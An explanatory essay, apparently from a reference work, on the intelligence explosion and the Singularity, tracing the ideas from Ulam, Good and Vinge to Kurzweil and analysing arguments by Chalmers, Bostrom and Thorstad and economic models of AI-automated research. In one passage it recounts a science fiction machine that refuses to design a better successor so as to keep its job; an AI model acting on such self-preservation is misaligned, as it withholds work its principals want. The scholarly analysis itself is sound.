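# The Intelligence Explosion and the Singularity: Technical Hypothesis or Transcendental Idea?

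## What do "intelligence explosion" and "Singularity" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems become good enough at AI research to speed it up, the resulting better systems speed it up further, and years of progress happen within months. The Singularity is an older and vaguer idea. It refers to a predicted turning point at which technology changes human life so deeply that earlier history offers little guide to what comes next. Many people who predict a Singularity expect an intelligence explosion to cause it, and writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

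For decades, mainly science fiction writers and a few mathematicians discussed the intelligence explosion and the Singularity. Companies and governments now have reason to care about them too. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that the leading companies aim to automate all of AI research and development. Critics have long argued that talk of a coming Singularity is religious prophecy in technical language. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which prediction they mean, because the terms have changed meaning several times.

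### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Histories of the word "singularity" usually start from a sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could not go on in its familiar form.

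In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has one at zero, where its value grows without bound. Ulam's conversation with von Neumann seems to have been about a civilisation changing past recognition, since just before this passage Ulam recorded von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science. The passage doesn't mention intelligent machines, or name a function or quantity that was heading for infinity.

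The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading systems are indeed neural networks.

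Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium in March 1993 (Vinge, 1993). He quoted both Ulam's sentence and Good's definition, but noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal technological progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and without it people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. He thought this intelligence might come from AI, but also from computer networks that "wake up", people merging closely with their computers, or biologists improving the human brain.

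Vinge also reprinted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Writing in 1993, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The best-known version comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes the Singularity as a future period, rather than a moment, in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each advance in information technology makes the next one easier, so capability grows exponentially. Unlike Good, who expected machines to leave people behind, Kurzweil expects people to merge with them.

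Accounts of the old remark had also changed a little by the time of Kurzweil's book. Ulam had written only that "one conversation centered on" the subject, without making clear whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity." Vinge presented the sentence as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann. Kurzweil gave it as von Neumann's own words and read it as claiming that progress is exponential, which is a stronger claim than "ever accelerating."

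Kurzweil dates the Singularity to about 2045. AI Impacts reconstructed his calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil put the combined capacity of all living human brains at around 10²⁶ computations per second. On his projections, the world would be adding at least that much computing power every year by the early 2030s. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars would buy that much, and a year's production would be a billion times the capacity of all living brains. He chose the 2040s because he judged that the events of the early 2030s would not yet change human capability profoundly enough, so the date depends on his judgement as well as on the trend in computing prices. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why a billionfold margin should mark the break when matching human capacity does not.

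In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite but look almost vertical to unenhanced humans, and he has never claimed that anything becomes infinite. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he kept his date for the Singularity and called the word a metaphor, borrowed from mathematics and physics because people at their present level of intelligence cannot comprehend such a radical shift.

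### Three claims under one word

Annoyed by the mixed meanings of "Singularity", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) separated three schools of thought in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group. He gave each school a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one.

- *Accelerating change.* Technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty will expect too little. On the strong version, progress follows curves so smooth that forecasters can date the arrival of AI with fair precision. Kurzweil is the chief advocate.
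- *Event horizon.* Human brains have produced all progress so far, and minds that improve on them will create a future different in kind. The strong version holds that nobody can predict that future at all. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. Yudkowsky assigns this school to Vinge, although Vinge's essay describes a runaway as well.
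- *Intelligence explosion.* Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. On the strong version each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence (minds vastly more powerful than human ones) before it meets physical limits. Good belongs here, and so does Yudkowsky.

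The core claims support each other, but Yudkowsky observed that the strong claims tend to contradict each other. A person can hold any one of them without the rest.

A forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 and predict what life will be like then. This forecast relies only on the idea of accelerating change. It conflicts with the event horizon view, which holds that we can't predict what smarter-than-human minds will do, and with the intelligence explosion view, which holds that the curve will change shape once those minds take over the design work.

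An event horizon could also occur on its own. Suppose a century of slow medical research produces one generation of people with far better brains, who find no way to improve themselves further. Everyone else would have trouble predicting what those people would do next, even though progress had not accelerated and no cycle of self-improvement had begun.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine the feedback loop without the other ideas. They point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, which does not suggest a general law that technology accelerates itself. They still work out the conditions under which a loop within AI research would speed up, and this would have little point if nobody could foresee anything beyond the arrival of smarter machines. "Recursive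 self-improvement" is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. They credit Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase and plausibly with inventing it. The process may speed up, hold steady or fade, so recursive self-improvement can occur without an explosion.

Yudkowsky added a fourth meaning, which he dreaded and called "Apocalyptism". It is the impression a newspaper reader gets when all the arguments are left out, that some nerds expect something huge to happen and it is all "geek religion". He meant this as a caricature, but scholars of religion have since made a much more careful case that ideas about the Singularity resemble religion.

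### A quantity, its growth and a break

Philosophers needed a definition broad enough to cover most of these claims and specific enough to test. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) collects essays on two quite different scenarios. In one, software minds improve themselves past human level. In the other, people enhance their own bodies and brains until they become a posthuman race. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, follows Eden and colleagues in giving any such hypothesis three components: a quantity, the claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

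Ulam's sentence has all three, with technological progress as the quantity. Good's passage also has them, but the quantity is machine intelligence. *The Technological Singularity: A Definition* (Eden, 2016) gives a stricter definition, which lists superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Ulam's sentence does not meet that definition, much as Vinge had suspected.

In the version given by Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents. The growth lasts until those agents are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and the break comes when humanity's fate depends largely on how it interacts with them. Any of these parts could be false independently of the others. Intelligence might not be one measurable quantity, growth might accelerate and then flatten, or machines might improve enormously while laws,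 factories and habits keep ordinary life roughly the same.

"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. A rise from 1 to 2 and a rise from 2 to 4 are both 100% increases, but the second is twice as large in absolute terms. Exponential growth therefore accelerates in absolute terms while its percentage rate stays constant. Thorstad notes that most authors who model an intelligence explosion have assumed faster growth, in which the percentage rate also keeps rising.

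### Two definitions from 2026

Researchers still disagree about what "intelligence explosion" means, and in September 2026 two groups defined it very differently. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

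If AI progress ran at ten times its present pace for one year and then fell back, that year would bring a decade of advances. Chan and colleagues would call this an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues would not, because nothing went to infinity or was on course to.

Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers, hardware or other outside inputs. This does not match the definition of Chan and colleagues either. Progress could sustain its own acceleration while speeding up by only a few per cent each year, and a very rapid burst could depend on a growing supply of chips and end when that supply stopped growing. So an economist who denies that an intelligence explosion is coming and a computer scientist who expects one soon may disagree only about what the term means. Below,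 "intelligence explosion" on its own has the sense that Chan and colleagues give it, and "singular growth" means growth that would reach infinity at a finite date.

### Training, compute and algorithmic efficiency

Developers make a modern AI system by training it. They start with a large network of adjustable numbers, feed it text, code and other data, and let a program adjust the numbers until the network's outputs improve. In mathematics and coding, models also attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. A large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

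All of this uses compute, meaning computing hardware and the time it spends running. An AI company needs compute to train new models, to run finished ones (including those that do research) and to test research ideas. Better chips, or more of them, provide more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training compute needed to match it by a factor of 700, or roughly a factor of 2.5 each year.

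Improvements in software also feed back into research faster than improvements in hardware, because a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, while new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. This is why there is special interest in a software intelligence explosion, which would be driven by better algorithms, data and code alone while the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed.

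### What "transcendental" could mean

Whether the Singularity is a technical hypothesis or a transcendental idea depends partly on what "transcendental" means. It might mean religious, a reading Kurzweil invites with his subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and his promise that people will live as long as they want. It might mean unknowable, as in Vinge's picture of a point past which present models fail. The philosopher Immanuel Kant similarly used "transcendental idea" for a concept of a completed whole that no experience could ever present. Or it might mean infinite, which the definition of Cunningham and colleagues literally requires.

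A claim can be transcendental in one of these senses and ordinary in the others. Kurzweil promises that the Singularity will release people from biological limits, but his Singularity stays finite. The infinity in Cunningham and colleagues' definition is a property of an equation and involves no promise. Chan and colleagues are concerned with the compression of years into months, which is, on its face, a claim about speed that people could disprove by measuring.

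## Why would a machine that designs better machines set off an explosion?

Good argued in two sentences that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He was answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine with a man's intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

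The first step is nearly true by definition. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that a machine better than people at designing machines can design a more intelligent machine than any that people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. This still assumes that a more intelligent machine is possible, and that a better designer produces better designs, not just the same designs faster. Good compared his machine with a single person, "any man however clever", but large companies build today's AI systems, so a machine that takes over the work has to outdo a company.

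A machine that designs a better machine would set off an explosion only if three more things were true, none of which Good stated: the new machine can design a better one in turn, each improvement is enough to make the next one possible, and the process doesn't reach a limit early.

Good's two sentences are consistent both with machines whose intelligence grows without limit and with machines that keep improving but never get far. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers. If each later gain is half the one before (5%, 2.5% and so on), every machine is better than its maker, but none exceeds the original designers by more than about 21%. If each gain stays at 10%, the 49th machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the designers.

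Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answers that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it fails. His version has three premises:

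1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries.
2. If there is, then within decades there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Chalmers calls this AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then within decades there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to continue.

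For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that engineers could eventually simulate. He also argues that people should be able to produce human-level intelligence faster than evolution did, because evolution had no foresight. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer babies. Copying a brain more exactly doesn't make it cleverer either. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer.

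The third premise describes the explosion, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that holds, a system 10% more intelligent than its creators can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The thesis only needs to hold for one kind of system that people can build, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It doesn't specify how long a generation takes. To support the "within decades" timescale, Chalmers also assumes that these systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

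Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing comparable across humans and machines, so Chalmers gives a second version of the argument that doesn't use the word. This version needs a capacity that amplifies itself. Programming ability would be one if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. The argument also needs a link between that capacity and something people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. If the link holds, reasoning ability explodes along with programming ability.

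This version makes it easier to see what could go wrong, and Chalmers sorts the possibilities into three kinds of obstacle.

- *Structural obstacles* mean that no capacity amplifies itself. Human intelligence may already be near the limit, people may not be intelligent enough to take the first step, or the gains may shrink from one generation to the next.
- *Correlation obstacles* mean that a capacity explodes without bringing much else along. Machines might become astonishing programmers and remain poor at science or at making peace.
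- *Manifestation obstacles* mean that the capacity exists but nobody uses it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, or a choice by people or machines to stop.

Chalmers thought that a choice to stop was the likeliest of all these. Among the structural obstacles he took shrinking gains most seriously.

### Does more intelligence bring proportionately better design?

Much of the argument depends on proportionality, but Chalmers gave little support for it. He wrote that 10% increases in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to gains of more than 10% in the next generation. He also argued from history that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

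Thorstad replies that the remark about breakthroughs only restates the thesis, so the Turing example is its only support. That example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that design ability produced large gains then and still expect the gains to shrink. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design computers. It is also not obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person.

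These objections challenge the support for the premise but leave open whether it is true. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on proportionality. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest, arguing that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That definition keeps the logic valid, but the argument then depends on whether gains of that size continue. Chalmers agreed that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may largely depend on this.

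A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley showed that the form of Good's argument proves little by itself. In the teacher's parallel argument, a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would then unquestionably be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the capacity of pupils' brains would limit the gains anyway. AI may well be different, since a designer of AI can change the learner as well as the lesson, but that difference doesn't follow from Good's two sentences.

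### Effort divided by resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom recast the argument as one about speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

*Rate of change in intelligence = design effort ÷ resistance to improvement*

Bostrom calls the effort "optimization power" and the resistance "recalcitrance". *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, labels the formula "true by definition". Resistance means the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit, so the formula cannot be false, and it gives no predictions until someone specifies how effort and resistance change. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities.

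Suppose that the system does all the research on itself, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the effort. What happens then depends on resistance.

| When intelligence doubles, resistance… | Intelligence then grows… |
|---|---|
| halves | towards infinity at a finite date (singular growth) |
| stays the same | exponentially |
| doubles | by the same amount each year |

Benthall worked out the case in which resistance rises with intelligence and concluded that there would be no explosion. He goes too far in saying that Bostrom never mentions this possibility, because Bostrom expected diminishing returns eventually for simulated brains. But Bostrom thought resistance would probably hold steady or fall around human level. Thorstad reports that if resistance falls in the model Bostrom used, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at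 18.

Bostrom also expected the effort put into improving AI to increase. Investors would invest heavily in human-level AI, and the system would later reach "crossover", after which its own work would drive most of its further improvement. He concluded that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years.

*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far an ordinary business is from crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This is a feedback loop, but far too weak to notice. To reach crossover, Google's products would have to supply most of what goes into making Google's products. The guide disputes Bostrom's argument for a fast passage, and identifies its most controversial step as the claim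 that heavy effort against low resistance would either produce explosive growth or bring crossover close.

Thorstad examined each of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low resistance. Three describe things that may well happen: engineers could tidy up the first simulated brain, a system could absorb a huge library, and its owners could buy more hardware. Thorstad accepts all this but sees no reason why it should add up to superintelligence. A commenter on the reading guide goes further, arguing that developers will probably have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. That was a good guess about reading, since developers now train models on enormous amounts of text long before the models can do research.

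Bostrom's two other reasons are that only one clever software insight might be missing, and that a system might pass a threshold beyond which it can apply general reasoning to its own design. Thorstad says that these merely restate the core hope behind the hypothesis. That seems fair. Although both accounts describe how an explosion could happen, a reader who doubted the explosion would doubt them on the same grounds. Another comment under the guide notes that one could say of any project that a single key insight might finish it.

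To derive resistance that falls as intelligence rises, Bostrom supposed that systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad's remaining objection is that, for hardware at least, the effort was not constant. According to the economists he cites, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, which means resistance was rising.

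### Does research get harder for machines too?

Bostrom's resistance and Chalmers's proportionality both raise the question of whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad argues that having a machine do the research does not help much, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

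He adds that a single slow component can limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers eliminated nine-tenths of a program's running time but couldn't shorten the last tenth, the program would run only ten times faster.

He also argues that adding computing power increases intelligence less than people suppose. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. The largest chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. However, how large the gains appear depends heavily on the scale used to measure them. Every extra 400 rating points in chess multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already conceded that if his argument succeeds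 on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure.

When Riley Harris summarised Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers offered counterarguments. One pointed out that standard economic models assume that ideas get harder to find and still predict accelerating growth, provided that AI can do most useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. In these models, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. But more AI workers generally need more chips, so this argument gives less support to a software intelligence explosion, in which the number of chips stays fixed.

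Another reader argued that humans must be close to the stupidest creatures that could design anything smarter than themselves, so there should be a good deal of room above them. This is a reason to doubt that improvement would reach a limit early. The same reader objected that the point about slow components would also have ruled out superhuman play at chess and Go, which machines have achieved. But those successes show that machines can surpass people at a task, not that one round of improvement gives a machine enough added ability to produce the next.

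Someone replied in the thread that Thorstad never meant diminishing returns to be decisive. In this view, they are one of several reasons for doubt, and people who expect an explosion need a strong argument to outweigh them. A reader asked what evidence short of an explosion would satisfy Thorstad.

Thorstad also argues only against growth by orders of magnitude. He allows that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, where several years of progress happen in a few months, might go no further than that.

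### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued against the idea in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He claimed that intelligence depends on its situation. For example, a human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days. In his account, most of what people call human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, so a single improved brain or program could not get far ahead of the civilisation around it. Chollet also treated science as an existing example of self-improvement, because its results make scientists more productive. In his view, it has advanced at a roughly linear pace even though the number of scientists grew exponentially.

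Yudkowsky wrote a reply the same year. He agreed that no mind could do well in every conceivable world, but argued that the actual world is regular enough for one kind of brain to master many problems its ancestors never met. He also argued that the tools and institutions of science improved while scientists' brains stayed much the same, so we cannot infer from the history of science what happens when research improves the researcher.

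Chalmers had answered similar worries, that AI would lack a body or a culture, by saying that engineers could supply both. This works against the claim that machines can't be intelligent at all, but less well against Chollet, who can reply that a culture and its laboratories take time to build, however intelligent the machine is. How much that delay matters depends on the task. A machine that does AI research needs code, papers and computers, which it can use without a body, but it also needs the results of experiments and may have to wait for them.

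Chollet's record of linear progress and Thorstad's examples of drugs and transistors share a weakness. They all come from research by human beings, whose numbers grew by a few per cent a year and whose abilities hardly changed. They give good reason to expect that ideas in AI will get harder to find, but don't settle whether machine researchers could improve and multiply fast enough to keep up with the growing difficulty.

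### What would be exploding?

So far "intelligence" has covered several things that could grow separately. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked what would increase if computing power rose sharply, and considered faster minds, more minds and more intelligent minds.

The neatest argument for an explosion relies on speed alone. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of its designers' work, and that AI systems become the designers. They finish the next doubling in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. These periods add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. The systems become faster in this scenario, but not more intelligent. Hutter observes that if a simulated society and its surroundings all sped up together, its members would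 notice only that the outside world had slowed down. Chalmers expects that they would discover their own speedup, because some processes would not have sped up with them.

If the minds speed up but their surroundings do not, the minds have more time to think about each observation. Hutter suspects that extra thought can extract only so much from limited information.

Extra computing power could instead go into more minds, each no more intelligent than before. A larger society invents more in a given time, and it might count as more intelligent as a whole, just as an ant colony seems cleverer than a single ant. Hutter doubts that this continues without limit, because he sees no clear sign that decisions get better as more individuals take part.

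Growth in intelligence itself is the hardest of the three to define. Hutter favours a measure he developed with Shane Legg, which scores a system from zero to one by how well it can achieve goals across a wide range of environments. He shows that whether growth looks like an explosion depends on how the score is expressed. If a chess program's score, I, rises steadily towards the maximum of 1, there is no sign of an explosion, but 1/(1 − I), calculated from the same games, grows towards infinity.

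Chalmers replies that speed and numbers might be enough, because a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be far beyond any human, even if its separate thoughts were no better than theirs. This matters for Chan and colleagues' definition, since many fast copies of a competent AI researcher could perhaps make years of progress in months without any of them being a genius. Hutter is more doubtful about a software intelligence explosion, calling it implausible with fixed computing resources even if algorithms improve, but he offers no calculation to support this.

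### Definitions and measurements

Some of the argument needs no evidence. A machine that surpasses people at design is, by definition, better at design than people are. Bostrom's formula is also a definition. If every generation is at least 10% more intelligent than the last, it follows arithmetically that the series will eventually pass any given level. The choice of scale is conceptual too, but it matters because the same chess program can appear to plateau on one scale and show runaway growth on another.

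The premises that produce an explosion are all empirical. Gains have to stay large from one generation to the next, AI has to do most of the work of improving AI, each round has to be quick, and people have to let the process continue. For the explosion to matter outside AI research, skill at AI research also has to bring other abilities with it. Researchers can measure how much extra progress they get from extra research effort today, and whether that amount is shrinking, even though they can't measure the intelligence of machines that don't exist yet.

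## When does the feedback speed up AI progress, and when does it fade?

Economists had an equation for research that keeps getting harder long before anyone applied it to an intelligence explosion. Charles Jones published it in the 1990s as a model of whole economies, in which more and more researchers were producing roughly steady growth. For AI software, Chan and colleagues write it like this:

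*rate of improvement = E^λ × A^(1 − β)*

A is software quality, measured for instance by how little compute the software needs for a given task. E is the amount of research labour. The rate of improvement is how much A rises per unit of time.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the speed of progress changes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, they make progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

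The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

*percentage growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β*

If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team's yearly percentage improvement halves each time the software doubles in quality. Whenever β is above 0, the software can keep improving at a steady percentage only if the workforce keeps growing, as it did for transistors.

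### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If a software improvement halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so E rises in proportion to A. Some improvements make each AI researcher more capable instead of cheaper. Chan and colleagues assume that these also raise E in proportion, but call that assumption "potentially questionable". Putting A in place of E gives:

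*percentage growth rate = a constant × A^(λ − β)*

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ ÷ β, which they call the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, every improvement lowers it. Bostrom's formula lacked such a rule for how effort and resistance change as the system improves.

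The ratio r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort put into software so far doubles. If r is 2, the software becomes four times as good and supports four times as many AI researchers, which is more than enough for the next doubling of effort.

In the economy as a whole, r seems to be far below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, so r is about 0.3. It still projects that productivity could rise about 50-fold in a decade, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace, because it assumes very fast growth in the number of AI researchers. A loop with a low r can't keep accelerating on its own output, but it can still produce a lot of progress if something outside it keeps adding labour.

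### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages from three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone are making training more efficient. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

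If r is 0.8 and β is still 1.01, λ is about 0.81, and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 40.5 months |
| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 7.9 months | 13.8 months | 76 months |

Software can still improve a lot while progress is fading. In every row it ends up 512 times as good, and with an r of 0.8 this takes a little over six years.

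The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when machines take over from people. That jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate around 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. If expert-level systems need no more compute to run than current ones, that is enough for the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

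If the jump made progress ten times as fast and r was 0.8, the nine doublings would take less than eight months, even though each would take longer than the last. In this model, progress can't keep accelerating when r is below 1, but years of progress could still happen within months.

The λ of 1.40 is odd because the standard model allows at most 1. It means that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast, so they help each other more than they get in each other's way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, keeps λ to at most 1 on the grounds that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. AI researchers may be more productive in larger numbers, but it seems more likely that some of the progress attributed to them came from something else that grew at the same time, such as compute.

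This affects the timetable because how fast progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, while data on steady growth can only be used to estimate their ratio. If λ is really 1 and the ratio is right, β is about 0.72 and progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months. If λ is 1 and β is right instead, r is 0.99 and progress never accelerates.

### Where the estimates of r come from

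The three-field averages come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error) and language processing. For output, they used existing estimates of how fast the software in each field had improved.

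Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide:

- *Computer vision:* 0.73 to 2.09
- *Reinforcement learning:* 0.38 to 2.71
- *Language models:* 1.07 to 3.21

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Even there, the count of papers misses ideas that came from other fields. For example, many language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. Counting every vision paper would not solve the problem, since most have nothing to do with language.

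Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. They divided the growth in software efficiency by a weighted average of the growth in staff and compute, with about two-thirds of the weight on compute. This gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. The estimate leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than research at OpenAI. Including it would lower the growth in inputs and so raise r.

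In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared software progress with growth in the number of human researchers across several fields. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. Tadepalli lists their range as 1 to 4, along with other researchers' estimate of 0.83 from computer chess. The published estimates suggest that acceleration is more likely, but they don't rule out a fade.

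Most of these estimates may also be too high for a software intelligence explosion, because they come from years in which compute grew very quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers and compute increased together, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from added compute. Some software improvements also depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains when a training run uses a lot of compute than when it uses little. If the stock of chips stopped growing, improvements of that kind would help less.

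Other omissions tend to make estimates understate the feedback. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although a crowd of mediocre researchers might never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has. Ho and Whitfill observe that an unlimited supply of copies of GPT-2 would probably change very little.

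### Compute for experiments

Experiments take compute, so if every extra researcher needs extra experiments, millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting. How serious this is depends on whether researchers can replace experiments with thought, for instance by choosing more carefully which ideas to test. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't.

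Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether compute and researchers are substitutes in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected staff numbers, wages, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If the companies responded by shifting heavily towards compute, the two are probably substitutes.

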